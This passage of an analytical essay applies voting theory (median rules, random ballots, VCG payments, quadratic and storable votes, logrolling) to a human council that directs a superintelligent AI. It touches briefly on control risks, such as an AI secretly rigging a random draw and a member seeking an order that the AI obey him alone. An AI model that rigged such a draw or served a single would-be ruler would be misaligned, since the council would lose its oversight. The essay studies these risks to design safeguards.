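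Even under plurality voting, the tie-breaking clause can affect whether a member gains by misreporting. In one of their examples, adapted here to a council of four, the AI stays idle unless one option has more first-place votes than any other. Two members name defence, one names medicine, and the fourth prefers idle, then medicine, then defence. If she names idle, defence wins. If she names medicine, medicine and defence tie at two votes each, and the AI stays idle, her first choice. A clause that favours inaction may be sensible for dangerous orders, but it can let members who prefer inaction gain by deliberately creating a tie.

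Dowding and van Hees also answer the complaint that strategic voting rewards the best informed. They see unequal information as the problem, and argue that the chance to vote strategically encourages people to learn how the rule works and what others want, which they consider good for democracy. They add that a strategy-proof rule does not prevent deception. In a two-candidate election, one side can still pretend that its opponent is certain to win so that the opponent's supporters stay home.

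This defence is weaker for a council with a superintelligence. If the AI could tell Ben what to put on his ballot, he could gain by voting strategically without learning much about Ana and Chen. Equal access to the AI would reduce the unfairness, as Dowding and van Hees's argument suggests, but it would not restore members' incentive to learn about each other.

The AI could also do the strategic reasoning for everyone. The revelation principle shows, roughly, that if strategic voting under some rule leads to a good stable outcome, the council can build the strategy into the rule. Members then report their true wishes, and the AI casts the votes that would have served each of them best. This saves effort and gives the AI accurate information. But honesty is generally a member's best choice only on average, given what they expect of the others. A member who knew exactly what the others had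 reported might still gain by lying. The members would also have to trust an AI that was voting for all of them.

### Orders that cannot be undone

Dowding and van Hees assume that people who lose to tactical voting will get another chance. They suggest, for example, that Nader's natural supporters were more willing to vote for John Kerry in 2004 because Bush supporters may have helped Nader in 2000. A council that discovered Ben's false March ballot could likewise change the AI's work in April. But if the March order was to publish the design of a weapon, discovering the false ballot in April would not undo the publication. Dowding and van Hees accept that manipulation may do great harm in some cases, and orders like this are probably among them.

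But a false ballot can also prevent an irreversible mistake. Suppose the council must decide whether to release a powerful technology now, test it for a year first, or cancel it. The members vote by the rule in the first section, where each names one option and Ana's choice wins if all three differ. Ana's first choice is to release now, and her second is to test. Ben's first choice is to cancel, and his second is to test. Chen's first choice is to test, and his second is to release now. If all three vote sincerely, the AI releases the technology at once. If Ben names testing instead, testing wins, and the council keeps the other two options open for a year.

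Under this rule, if one member gains by misreporting while the other two vote sincerely, the council moves to an option that a majority prefers to the sincere result. A member can gain only when all three favour different options. Ana already gets her way in that case, so only Ben or Chen can gain, by naming the other's favourite, and both of them prefer the new result. The Borda count does not guarantee this. Under it, Ben's false ballot moved the AI from medicine to defence, although Ana and Chen both preferred medicine. A council choosing a rule for irreversible orders should therefore ask what outcome a successful misreport could produce, as well as whether one is possible.

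A check for misreporting should also cover whether the other members can respond before the AI acts. A waiting period and published ballots would give Ana and Chen time to notice that Ben had ranked medicine below idle, a ranking he had never suggested in a meeting. A final vote between the two highest-scoring options would stop him even if they didn't notice. Medicine gets 6 points from Ana and Chen alone, and Ben can raise space to at most 5, so medicine reaches the final whatever he reports. It then beats defence 2–1. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem still applies to the combined rule, though, so in some other profile a member could gain by changing which options reach the final.

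## Rules under which misreporting never pays, and what they cost

A council can make misreporting pointless by using one of the exceptions to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. It can let one member decide, allow only two options, vote only on questions where members' preferences follow a simple pattern, or add chance to the count. This should matter more to a council with a superintelligence than to most committees. If an honest ballot is always Ben's best one, the AI cannot find him a better one, however well it predicts Ana's and Chen's votes.

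Ben's menu is the set of results he could bring about by changing his ballot while everyone else's stay fixed. Under all these rules, an honest ballot always gets each member their favourite result on their menu. A rule is strategy-proof exactly when it has this property. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove this equivalence for AI training, building on 1990 work by Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg.

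### One member decides

If Ana always decides, her menu contains every option and Ben's and Chen's menus contain only the option she chooses, so nobody gains by lying. But the AI then obeys one person, which the council presumably exists to prevent.

A fixed rotation shares power by letting members take turns deciding, perhaps Ana in January, Ben in February and Chen in March. Honest reports are still best on each question, as long as ballots cannot affect the calendar. But whoever schedules the questions can now choose who decides them. An order can also have effects after its author's month ends. In January, Ana could commit the whole year's capacity to medicine or tell the AI to ignore Ben. A rotation therefore needs limits on what one order can do, and the council must set those limits by some other rule. Even a member with a disastrous wish is certain to get a turn, within nine turns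 in a council of nine.

### Only two options

Majority voting between two options is strategy-proof for an odd number of members, but members can still compete over which two options are put to the vote. When their preferences form a cycle, whoever chooses the pair can decide the winner. If the members vote on which pair to allow, the procedure has more than two possible results and the theorem applies again.

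Majority voting on two options therefore suits questions that have only two answers, such as whether to approve a particular design. Many questions seem to have only two answers but have more. For example, a vote on whether to shut a system down now or run it for another year leaves out shutting it down next month.

### The median on a line

Suppose two more members, Dina and Emil, join the council, which must decide how many billions of dollars to spend on data centres next year. Ana wants 10, Chen 20, Dina 40, Ben 70 and Emil 90. Their preferences are single-peaked. The council adopts the median, which is the middle report. The table compares this with taking the average:

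| Ben's report | Median of the five | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|
| 70 (honest) | 40 | 46 |
| 190 | 40 | 70 |
| 30 | 30 | 38 |
| 0 | 20 | 32 |

Under the median, Ben gains nothing by exaggerating. His honest report of 70 is already above the middle, so raising it leaves the same number of reports on each side of the median. Reporting less than 40 would move the result further from the 70 he wants. The middle two of the other four reports are 20 and 40, so Ben can only get a result between those figures, and his honest report gives 40. Under the average, he can get exactly 70 by reporting 190.

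Ben and Emil cannot gain by working together either. Only members who want 40 or less could raise the median by changing their reports, and those members don't want it higher.

The median belongs to a larger family of rules. In *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, Moulin (1980) studied rules for single-peaked preferences in which members report only their best points. He proved that if such a rule is strategy-proof, treats members equally and never picks a result that everyone likes less than some other, it takes the median of the members' reports and a set of fixed phantom reports, with one fewer phantom than there are members.

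A council of five therefore adds four phantoms. If two are at zero and two at the maximum, they cancel out and the result is the ordinary median. If all four are at zero, the lowest report wins, so the council spends 10. If three are at zero and one is at the maximum, the second-lowest report wins, so it spends 20. A council could use low phantoms to make decisions such as how much risk to accept more cautious, and members would still do best by reporting honestly. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) likewise finds that rules of this kind cannot be manipulated, whereas averaging can.

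A council may also want to leave the AI some discretion by giving it a range. If three members report 10–30, 20–50 and 40–80, taking the median of the lower ends and the median of the upper ends gives 20–50. According to *Strategy-proof interval aggregation* (2026), a rule for combining ranges can be efficient, strategy-proof and fair to all members only if the number of members is odd and the rule is a median. A council that plans to give such orders should therefore have an odd number of seats.

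All these guarantees fail if preferences are not single-peaked. In the earlier missile-shield example, Ana wants no shield, Chen wants half a shield and Ben wants a full one, so the median is half. But Ben would rather have no shield than half of one. If he reports "none", the median becomes none, and he gains. The council cannot detect this if members report only their best points.

### Medians on several questions

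Separate medians may not fit together. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chen are dividing the AI's capacity:

| Member | Medicine | Defence | Space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| Ben | 10 | 70 | 20 |
| Chen | 20 | 10 | 70 |
| Median | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The medians add up to 60 per cent, which leaves 40 per cent unallocated. If the council scales them up to 100 per cent, each purpose gets a third. But Ana can then report 90, 10 and 0, which changes the medians to 20, 10 and 20 and the scaled shares to 40, 20 and 40. Medicine gets more, defence gets exactly the share she wanted, and the overall result is closer to her wishes. Scaling therefore lets members gain by misreporting again. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* proves that for all but simply connected questions, no non-manipulable rule can accept every consistent set of reports, always return a consistent answer, and treat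 both members and possible answers even-handedly.

Misreporting is easier to prevent when the answers can vary independently. In the earlier example about defence's share and the share of the AI's actions that need human approval, the medians were 30 and 20. If members judge a result by its distance from their best points, honest reports remain best. The three members' distances from this result add up to about 76, compared with a smallest possible total of 75.

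*Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (Jia, 2026) proves that with three or more members and any number of questions, no strategy-proof rule that treats members equally has a better worst case than taking the median on each question separately. The total distance under that rule is at worst about 1.55 times the minimum. Rules that treat members unequally can sometimes do better. With four members and at least three questions, counting one member's report twice lowers the worst case from at least 1.49 times the minimum to 1.41. A four-member council might therefore have a reason besides breaking ties to give its chair a double vote.

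Whoever chooses the questions can still change the result, even under a rule that gives members no reason to misreport. If the council asks instead about the sum of the two shares and the gap between them, the median sum is 60 and the median gap is 20, which gives 40 per cent to defence and 20 to approval. Defence's share rises from 30 to 40, although all three members report honestly both times.

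### Approval voting

In approval voting, each member marks as many options as they like, and the option with the most marks wins. If members care only whether the result is acceptable, an honest ballot marks every option they accept and no others.

Suppose the council breaks ties in a fixed order and Ana marks exactly the options she finds acceptable. If one of them wins, she already has all she wants. If an unacceptable option wins, removing marks from acceptable options or adding marks to unacceptable ones would not help an acceptable option overtake it. When every member only divides options into acceptable and unacceptable, majorities also cannot cycle, because one option beats another head to head exactly when more members find it acceptable.

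The method stops being strategy-proof once members prefer some acceptable options to others. Suppose Ana accepts medicine and defence but prefers medicine, Ben accepts only defence, and Chen accepts only medicine. If each marks every option they accept, medicine and defence tie 2–2, and the tie-breaking clause might favour defence. Ana can make medicine win 2–1 by leaving defence unmarked.

Approval voting therefore suits pass-or-fail judgments, such as which of several containment designs are safe enough. But a superintelligence might draft twenty designs that everyone accepts. The tie-breaking clause would then determine which one is used, or the AI would if the council left the choice to it. Members who really were indifferent would not mind, but leaving the choice to the AI would also give it every decision they had not thought to care about.

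### Drawing one ballot by lot

Under a random ballot, each member names an option, and the council draws one ballot and adopts the option written on it. Ben's ballot matters only if the council draws it, and then the AI does what he wrote, so he should write his true favourite.

Gibbard (1977) showed in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* that every strategy-proof rule that uses chance is a lottery over rules that are either unilateral, meaning only one member's ballot can affect the result, or duple, meaning only two fixed options can ever win. Strategy-proof here means that no member can gain by misreporting, whatever the strengths of preference behind their ranking, when members judge a lottery by its average value to them.

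*Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs* (2015) notes that only lotteries over dictators remain if the rule must also never pick an option when everyone prefers another. Brandl (2015) explains in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* that if every member must have the same chance of being the dictator, only the random ballot remains. Brandl also shows that when members may be indifferent between options, no version of the random ballot is both efficient and strategy-proof.

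Barbera (1977), in *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance*, proved that a rule that leaves little to chance and respects unanimous wishes is either manipulable or dictatorial. A council therefore can't remove the incentive to misreport by voting normally and drawing lots only to break ties.

Suppose one member of a council of nine wants the AI to obey him alone, and the other eight are horrified by the idea. Under a random ballot, he has a one in nine chance of getting his wish at each vote. His chance of having won at least once passes one half at the sixth vote and reaches 76 per cent after a year of monthly votes. There are no more votes after he wins, so if any member can call a vote, he can keep calling them until he does.

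The council could limit the damage by writing a list of permitted orders in advance. The list does not depend on the ballots, so the rule stays strategy-proof. Letting members strike options off the list at each meeting would not work, because they could strike out one another's favourites.

A random ballot also never selects a compromise that is nobody's favourite, even if all nine members have different favourites and rank that compromise second.

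Another strategy-proof rule is to draw two options at random and take a majority vote between them. If the list has ten options and the eight other members rank the would-be ruler's wish last, it loses every vote. But if he submitted two versions of his wish among the ten, the council would draw both one time in 45 and have to choose one of them. Limiting each member to one submission prevents this. The drawback of the rule is that any given option is drawn only one time in five, so even a unanimous favourite is usually not chosen.

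*The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* (2015) finds that, among strategy-proof rules, lotteries over dictators are best at choosing options that members rank first, while lotteries over two-option votes are best at avoiding options that members rank last. A council that commands a superintelligence should probably care more about avoiding last-ranked options, at least for orders it cannot undo.

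The council must also make sure the draw isn't rigged. An AI that ran it in secret could choose the result and claim it was random, so the council would do better to draw numbered balls in front of everyone.

### Training an AI on reports that members may falsify

Kleine Buening and colleagues study the same conflict when several people train one AI. Each person compares two possible AI actions in each of a fixed set of situations and says which they prefer. The researchers assume that every action has known, measurable features, such as how much it helps medicine. Each person values an action by multiplying each feature by a personal weight and adding up the results. People usually pick the action they value more, and do so more reliably when the difference is large. The training method estimates everybody's weights from their answers and looks for the behaviour with the highest average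 value. A person misreports by answering as if their weights were different.

Suppose Ana values only medicine and Ben only defence. Plan A contributes 0.5 to each, and Plan B contributes 0.75 to medicine and nothing to defence. Plan A wins on total value, 1 to 0.75. If Ana pretends to dislike defence as much as she likes medicine, Plan A appears to be worth nothing to her, so Plan B wins by 0.75 to 0.5 and Ana gets 0.75 instead of 0.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a method designed to help the worst-off person can be manipulated in much the same way.

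Their proof that one dishonest person can ruin the result, mentioned earlier, works as follows for a council of nine. Eight members give the first feature a weight of 1, and the ninth gives the second feature a weight of 1. Nobody values the third. The method accepts weights up to 8. Plan A has 0.99 of the first feature and nothing else. Plan B has 0.01 of the second feature and almost 1 of the third. Under the members' true weights, Plan A is worth 7.92 in total and Plan B is worth 0.01. If the ninth member claims a weight of 8 on the third feature, Plan B appears to be worth almost 8 and wins. The ninth member gains 0.01, and the other eight go from 0.99 each to nothing.

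The example depends on the eight having mild preferences while the liar claims the strongest preference the method accepts. A lower cap on the weights would weaken the attack, but it would also stop members with strong feelings from fully expressing them.

### The 1/k bound for councils of three and nine

A strategy-proof training method avoids this, but it is subject to the 1/k limit on average benefit described earlier. Kleine Buening and colleagues derive the limit by treating each possible behaviour as an option in a vote, so that Gibbard's theorems apply.

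Suppose each member has a pet project worth 10 to them and nothing to anyone else, and a joint project is worth 9 to everybody. A dictator chooses their own pet project, and so does a member whose ballot is drawn at random. The total benefit is then 10, which is 37 per cent of the 27 that the joint project would have produced in a council of three, and 12 per cent of the 81 it would have produced in a council of nine. As the joint project's value to each member approaches 10, these shares fall towards a third and a ninth. Lotteries over two-option votes do no better, because with enough possible joint projects the draw almost never includes the one that everybody values.

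Part of the proof assumes at least four people, but the part about methods that use chance does not, so the bound also covers a council of three. The bound limits only what the method can guarantee. If two of three members share a favourite, for example, a random ballot does much better than a third. But shared second choices are common in councils, since members often look for a plan that everyone can live with. The bound also assumes that one member's benefit can be added to another's, which Arrow doubted.

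### A median method for training

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that avoids the bound by making additional assumptions. It estimates each person's weights, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses the behaviour that scores best under those medians. Because the estimates are uncertain, it judges each behaviour by its lowest score over the plausible range of weights.

The most important assumption is that the AI can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. The best behaviour then has as much as possible of every feature with a positive median weight and as little as possible of the rest. People are in effect voting for more or less of each feature, and exaggerating a weight does not give anyone an extra vote. If the method knew the reported weights exactly, honest reporting would always be best for each person. Because it estimates them, a person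 can still gain a little by misreporting, but the limit on that gain halves when everyone answers four times as many questions. The questions must also cover the whole range of behaviour that false answers might produce, not only the best behaviour.

This assumption fails on the council's main question, which is how to divide the AI's capacity among medicine, defence and space. The AI cannot give more to one without giving less to another. The assumption is more plausible for questions such as how cautious and how detailed the AI's reports should be.

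The method also does not account for how strongly people feel. Suppose Ana gives a feature a weight of 10, while Ben and Chen each give it −1. The average is positive, but the median is −1, so the AI minimises the feature even though it would have done more good than harm. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that such losses shrink as the number of people grows, if their weights are like random draws from one population. A council of three to fifteen is too small to rely on this, and members who represent rival departments are not random draws.

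### Follow-up work in 2026

Wojtowicz and colleagues ask how to combine weights that people report directly, rather than weights estimated from their answers. They also assume that people value known features, but not that the AI can vary each feature independently. They prove that voting separately on each case the AI will face is strategy-proof, and so is deciding each case as a randomly chosen person would. The second rule doesn't require a separate model for each person, because a single model whose answers vary at random can give everyone the same average benefit, exactly or as closely as the developer likes.

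Their results also qualify the earlier finding that ordinary training on pooled answers rewards misreporting. If people answer without errors, and the training questions match the cases that the AI later faces, pooled training amounts to a strategy-proof vote on each case. The findings differ because their AI gives each answer in proportion to its support, instead of always choosing the highest-scoring one. A council that wants one definite order doesn't get this protection against misreporting.

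The random method can still lose almost all the achievable benefit when a few people care intensely about something that most people mildly oppose. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested it on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, and it lost only a limited part of the benefit, but most of these people had nothing personal at stake, unlike the members of a council. An AI that used this method for thousands of cases a day would follow the would-be ruler in about a ninth of them.

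Other recent work, including *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026), keeps people honest by adjusting their influence or pay over many rounds.

| Rule | When misreporting never pays | Price |
|---|---|---|
| One member decides | Always | The AI obeys one person |
| Fixed rotation | Ballots cannot affect the calendar, and no order binds later members | The scheduler chooses who decides, and every reckless member gets a turn |
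| Majority vote on two options | No third option can ever win, and the number of members is odd | Whoever picks the two options can often pick the result |
| Median | Preferences are single-peaked along a line fixed in advance | Linked questions can get inconsistent answers, and the wording can change the result |
| Approval voting | Members care only whether the result is acceptable | It ignores preferences among acceptable options, and ties may leave the choice to the AI |
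| Random ballot | Each member has one favourite, and the draw is fair | In a council of nine, one member's disastrous wish wins one vote in nine |
| Majority vote on two options drawn by lot | The list does not depend on the ballots, the draw is fair and the number of members is odd | With ten options, even a unanimous favourite misses the draw four times in five |
| Median training method | Approximately, if the AI can vary each feature independently and members answer many well-chosen questions | It ignores strength of feeling, and small councils can lose much of the benefit |

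## Making misreports costly with payments and vote budgets

Most of the strategy-proof rules in the previous section ignore how strongly members feel, so a council that uses one may pass over the plan that would do its members the most good. Economists have tried to solve this by asking members how much an order matters to them and charging them for the influence of their answer. A member can still change the result by answering falsely, but would pay more than the change is worth to them.

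### Paying for the loss imposed on others

Suppose the council must choose between orders A and B. Ana would pay up to $10,000 to get A instead of B, while Ben and Chen would each pay up to $4,000 to get B instead of A. Support for A totals $10,000 and support for B totals $8,000, so the AI carries out A. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment, which three economists developed between 1961 and 1973, a member pays only if their report changes the result, and the payment equals the loss that the change imposes on the others. Without Ana, B would have won, so she pays $8,000, the combined loss to Ben and Chen. Ben and Chen pay nothing, because A would have won without either of them.

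Ana's price for A is 8 whatever she reports, because it depends only on the other two reports. If A were worth only 7 to her, an honest report would give her B. She could get A by claiming 9, but she would pay 8 for something worth 7 to her. Ben can get B by claiming −7, but he would pay 6 for something worth 4 to him.

| Ana | Ben | Chen | Total | Order | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | −4 | −4 | +2 | A | Ana pays 8 |
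| +10 | −7 | −4 | −1 | B | Ben pays 6, Chen pays 3 |
| +10 | −100 | −100 | −190 | B | nobody pays |

The last row shows what happens if Ben and Chen agree to exaggerate together. B wins by so much that removing either member's report alone would not change the result, so neither pays. Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, calls this perhaps the most severe defect of the method. Any two members can do it, and the others can't usefully respond even if they expect it. Ana could report +1,000 and get A, but she would have to pay 200.

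Ben and Chen are a majority of three, so they could have won B by an ordinary vote. The danger is greater in a larger council. If seven members of nine value A at +10 each and the other two claim −100 each, the two get B without paying anything, although they would lose a majority vote 7–2. The previous section's would-be ruler would need only one accomplice. According to Weyl, limiting the size of reports doesn't solve the problem, because a low limit stops members with strong feelings from expressing them, and a higher one still lets slightly larger groups exploit the rule.

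The council also has to get rid of the 8 that Ana pays. If Ben and Chen share it, Ben can gain by reporting −5.9 instead of −4. A still wins, by 0.1, but Ana now pays 9.9 and Ben's half rises from 4 to 4.95. To keep reports honest, the council must destroy the money or send it to somebody unconnected to any member, who may be hard to find when the AI's orders affect everybody. In the example, choosing A instead of B is worth 2 to the members in total and costs them 8. An ordinary majority vote would have chosen B, the worse order, but left the members better off because nobody would have paid. Weyl notes that the money destroyed can often exceed the improvement over majority voting.

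Members also need enough cash to cover what they claim, since anyone who can't pay may as well exaggerate. Weyl describes the first laboratory tests of the method as disastrous and says groups have almost never used it for collective decisions. Weyl was promoting a rival method, so this assessment may be biased, but arithmetic alone shows that the trick with two false reports works.

### Buying votes at a quadratic price

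The alternative is quadratic voting, in which members buy votes for or against an order and pay the square of the number they buy. One vote costs 1, two cost 4 and three cost 9. Lalley and Weyl (2014) explain in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* that a member keeps buying until a little more voting power costs as much as it is worth, which is the member's stake multiplied by the chance that it tips the result. That cost rises in proportion to the votes already bought. If all members see the same chance of tipping the result, they therefore buy votes in proportion to their stakes, and the side with more at stake wins.

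Suppose Ana, Ben and Chen all think that an extra vote raises their side's chance by 20 percentage points, and that they can buy fractions of a vote. An extra vote is worth 2 to Ana, so she buys one. It is worth 0.8 each to Ben and Chen, so they buy 0.4 each. A wins by 1 to 0.8, in proportion to the stakes of 10 and 8. If the price were the cube of the number of votes, Ana would buy about 0.82 and the others 0.52 each, and B would win. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) describes the general result that, if voters agree on the chance that one more vote decides the outcome, a quadratic price is the only price that always leads to the choice with the greatest total value.

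Quadratic voting also solves the problem of what to do with the payments. Ana's payment depends only on how many votes she buys. Ben can't increase it, so the council can divide it equally among the other members.

The weak point is the assumption that members agree on the chance of tipping the result. Lalley and Weyl show that they would not quite agree, even if everybody voted optimally. When opinion leans one way, a rare member with an extreme stake on the other side buys enough votes to overturn the result alone. This hardly matters in a large electorate, because the chance that such a person exists falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of voters, and nearly everybody else buys votes in proportion to their stakes. *Quadratic Voting*, a working paper on the same method, finds that the waste generally shrinks at that rate too. These results describe what happens as an electorate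 grows, so they put no useful limit on the waste in a council of five, where every member's purchase is a large part of the total.

The theorems also assume that voters don't know one another's stakes, but council members often have a good idea of them. Suppose Ana values A at +10 and four colleagues value it at −2 each, so A is better in total by 2. Ana would pay at most 10, which buys about 3.16 votes. The four can beat her by buying 0.8 votes each for only 0.64 per person, because the quadratic price makes it much cheaper for four people to buy the same number of votes than for one. But if Ana expects to lose, she will buy nothing, and her colleagues will have wasted their money. If they buy less next time, she can win cheaply. No set of purchases is stable, and the result depends on how well the members guess one another's plans.

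Two members can also change the outcome by making a pact. In the three-member example, Ben and Chen each buy 0.4 votes. If they agree to count each other's benefit as their own, each buys 0.8, and their 1.6 votes defeat Ana's 1. Weyl estimates that in a Californian referendum a secret pact of three to seven people with extreme stakes could do serious damage. If the public suspected a pact, everybody else would buy more votes, and the same damage might take about a thousand conspirators. These estimates are approximations, not proofs, and a council has no large public to buy more votes in response.

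### Saving votes for the questions that matter most

Members can also give up something other than money in exchange for influence. Posner and Weyl (2017) think that versions of quadratic voting that use an artificial currency answer the most important criticisms. A simpler design, which the economist Alessandra Casella proposed, gives each member a stock of votes to spread over a series of yes-or-no questions. A member who uses more votes on one question has less influence over the rest.

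The Governing Council of the European Central Bank, which met every month to decide whether to change interest rates, inspired these storable votes. Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006), in *An experimental study of storable votes*, worked out how much the method should help and then tested it. In their version, each member has one regular vote on every question, plus as many bonus votes as there are questions. Members learn how much a question matters to them only when it comes up, and everybody sees how many votes the others have spent.

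The table gives their predictions as a percentage of the possible benefit. Zero is the result of tossing a coin whenever members disagree, and 100 is the result of always choosing the side with more at stake.

| Members | Ordinary majority | Storable votes, two questions | Storable votes, three questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 37 | 52.6 |
| 3 | 85.7 | 80.4 | 80.7 |
| 4 | 73.2 | 83.3 | 84.6 |
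| 5 | 88.3 | 86 | 85.7 |
| 6 | 80.8 | 86.5 | 86.1 |
| 7 | 88.6 | 87.5 | 86.3 |

Storable votes help even-numbered councils, where ordinary voting often produces ties. They do slightly worse than ordinary voting in small odd-numbered councils that decide only two or three questions. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chen each have four votes to use across two questions. If Ben and Chen each cast three on the first question and Ana casts one, Ana has three votes left and they have one each, so she wins the second question 3–2 even if she hardly cares about it.

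This can happen by chance, but a member who controls the list of questions could also arrange it. Ana might first propose something that horrifies Ben and Chen, let them spend their votes on defeating it, and then propose what she wants. A council of three could prevent this by limiting each member to two votes on the first question. Each member would then have between two and three votes left, so one member could never outvote the other two.

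Casella and colleagues tested storable votes on 182 students at Caltech and UCLA in 13 sessions. The students voted in groups of two, three or six on two or three proposals in a row, and in nearly every session they repeated this for 30 rounds with new groups. A computer gave each student a random value between −100 and 100 for each proposal, and students earned money whenever a vote went their way. Compared with one vote per proposal, storable votes raised the share of the possible benefit by 38 points in pairs and 4 points in groups of six, but lowered it by 3 points in groups of three. The results were very close to the predictions.

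The students did not vote exactly as the theory recommends, but nearly all of them cast more votes when they cared more, and that was enough for the method to work. A council would therefore not need a superintelligence to tell its members how to divide their votes. But the students had little at stake, their preferences were unrelated to one another's, and they had no reason to form lasting alliances. The experiment is stronger evidence that people can use the method than that a council could rely on it.

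Storable votes also give a permanent minority some influence. If Ben and Chen agree on everything, Ana loses every ordinary vote in which she disagrees with them, but with a vote budget she can win the few questions that matter most to her. Casella, Palfrey and Riezman argue in *Minorities and Storable Votes* (2005) that storable votes can do this without reducing the total benefit.

### Limiting how often members can claim strong feelings

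Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, proved a much more general result for long series of questions. In their method, members state how strongly they feel about each question, but each may claim a strong feeling only as often as the council expects such feelings to occur.

Suppose Ana and Ben face two questions. Ana wants "yes" on both, and the first is worth 2 to her and the second 1. Ben wants "no" on both, and the first is worth 1 to him and the second 2. If they toss a coin for each question, each gets 1.5 on average. If each must instead name one question as the more important, Ana wins the first and Ben the second, and each gets 2. Ana would do worse by naming the second question, because Ben names it too and they would again toss a coin for both.

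With more questions, the rule sets a quota for every kind of answer. If strong yes, weak yes, weak no and strong no are equally likely, each member must give each answer twice over eight questions. The AI adopts the side with the stronger claims and tosses a coin if the two sides are equal. Swapping a strong claim for a weak one would only move a member's influence from a question they care about to one they care about less.

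Chance will sometimes force members to misstate their feelings. If Ana feels a strong yes on three of the eight questions, she must give a different answer on one of them. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that the share of answers that are forced errors is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so asking a hundred times as many questions cuts the error rate to about a tenth. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects the original paper's definition of approximately truthful reporting, but the theorem still holds.

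The method needs no money, and each member only has to judge which of their own wishes are stronger. A council can give Ana's strong claims the same weight as Ben's because that seems fair, without deciding whether the two feel equally strongly.

The quota rule also defends against pacts, unlike the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment. Suppose Ben and Chen agree to claim a strong no whenever Ana claims a strong yes. Each stays within his quota, but their answers now follow hers more closely than they would by chance. The rule checks for such patterns and replaces the suspicious answers with random ones that fit the quotas. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that the gain from any pact shrinks towards zero as the number of questions grows.

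The check depends on members' feelings being independent of one another. On a real council, two members from allied departments might honestly oppose Ana on most questions, and the rule would reject their answers as collusion. Somebody must also set the quotas of strong claims. A member whose department has more at stake should get a larger quota, so every member has a reason to argue that theirs does.

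### What members would pay with

Ana's payment of 8 discourages a false report only if she would miss the money. If a superintelligence can produce most of what money buys, she might not. Members could instead pay in something that would probably remain scarce, such as land, the AI's time or influence over the council. But if they paid in AI time, those who started with the most would have the most influence over what the AI did with the rest. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) likewise warn in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, which studies an AI that serves several people, that willingness to pay is a poor guide to how much people care when their wealth is unequal. Other researchers have designed payments for people whose answers train an AI, but Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical in that setting.

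Fickinger and colleagues suggest a way to discourage lying without payments. People first do some work that matters to them, and the AI learns what they want by watching. In a council, each member might direct a small allotment of AI time, and the AI would then divide the rest based on how members used theirs. Ana could pretend to care only about medicine, but she would have to use her own allotment on it. In a three-person vote on three options, Fickinger and colleagues find that the share of preferences open to manipulation falls from a third to a ninth when the direct results of a person's own choice count as much as the AI's response.

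If members care enough about their own allotments, they always do best by reporting honestly. But a superintelligence's shared work would probably be worth far more to them than any small allotment, so they would sacrifice an allotment to influence that work. The council could enlarge the allotments until they mattered, but it would then have little left to decide together.

No charge can deter members from seeking an order that gives one of them control of the currency. If Ana wins an order that the AI obey her alone, she can immediately have it return her payment.

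### A long stream of orders and one very large one

Vote budgets avoid part of this problem, because a saved vote is valuable as long as the council has more questions to decide, however cheap other goods become. A very fast AI would also raise far more questions than a human staff, and linking decisions works better when there are more of them. Members would probably need software to answer thousands of questions for them, but they could still set the priorities themselves.

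The mathematics assumes, however, that the questions are all of the same kind, with stakes drawn from the same range, and that members care almost as much about later questions as about the present one. A council's most important order might matter more than all the others combined. Suppose nine members each have one regular vote a month and twelve bonus votes for the year. One member saves all his bonus votes until December and then proposes that the AI obey him alone. If the other eight have used theirs, he wins 13–8. If each of them had kept one bonus vote, they would win 16–13, but they would have to know that they needed to keep it. He loses nothing by using all his votes, because they expire after December and he would not need them if he won.

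Quotas on strong claims have a different weakness. If "strong" is the highest claim available, a member who could lose everything can claim no more than one who faces a disappointing budget. The council could add a claim for extreme cases and let each member use it once. But the would-be ruler would have one too, and a member who had already used theirs could not match his claim.

Vote budgets therefore suit ordinary, reversible orders. For an order that cannot be undone, or that changes who commands the AI, the council would do better to ignore saved votes and require a large majority of members. It would then need to decide which orders require that majority, and members who have saved votes will want few orders to require it.

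## Dealing with vote trading

Vote budgets let a member shift influence from a question she cares little about to one that matters more to her. Members can do much the same without a special rule by making a deal. For example, Ana votes for Ben's proposal, which she dislikes a little, in exchange for his vote for hers. This is vote trading, or logrolling. Arthur Bentley, an early American political scientist, called it "the most characteristic legislative process" in 1908. Direct records are rare because legislators have little reason to advertise votes against their constituents' interests. Casella and Palfrey (2017), in *Trading Votes for Votes*, cite work by Thomas Stratmann that found such votes in the U.S. Congress and attributed a substantial fraction of them to trades. Casella and Macé (2020) add that member states of international organisations also trade votes.

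### Three orders and eight packages

Suppose each member proposes one large project for the AI. Ana's is medical, Ben's is military and Chen's is in space. Each project is worth 5 to its proposer and −3 to each of the others, because it uses capacity they want for something else. The council can adopt any combination. If it votes on the projects one at a time and everybody votes sincerely, each project fails 2–1 and every member gets 0.

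Ana and Ben can do better by trading votes. If each votes for the other's order, both orders pass and each of them gets 5 − 3 = 2, while Chen loses 3 on each order and ends at −6. Chen can then offer to vote for medicine if Ana stops supporting defence. Medicine passes alone, leaving Ana at 5 and Ben and Chen at −3 each. But Ben and Chen can vote medicine down. That returns everyone to 0, and Ana and Ben can trade again.

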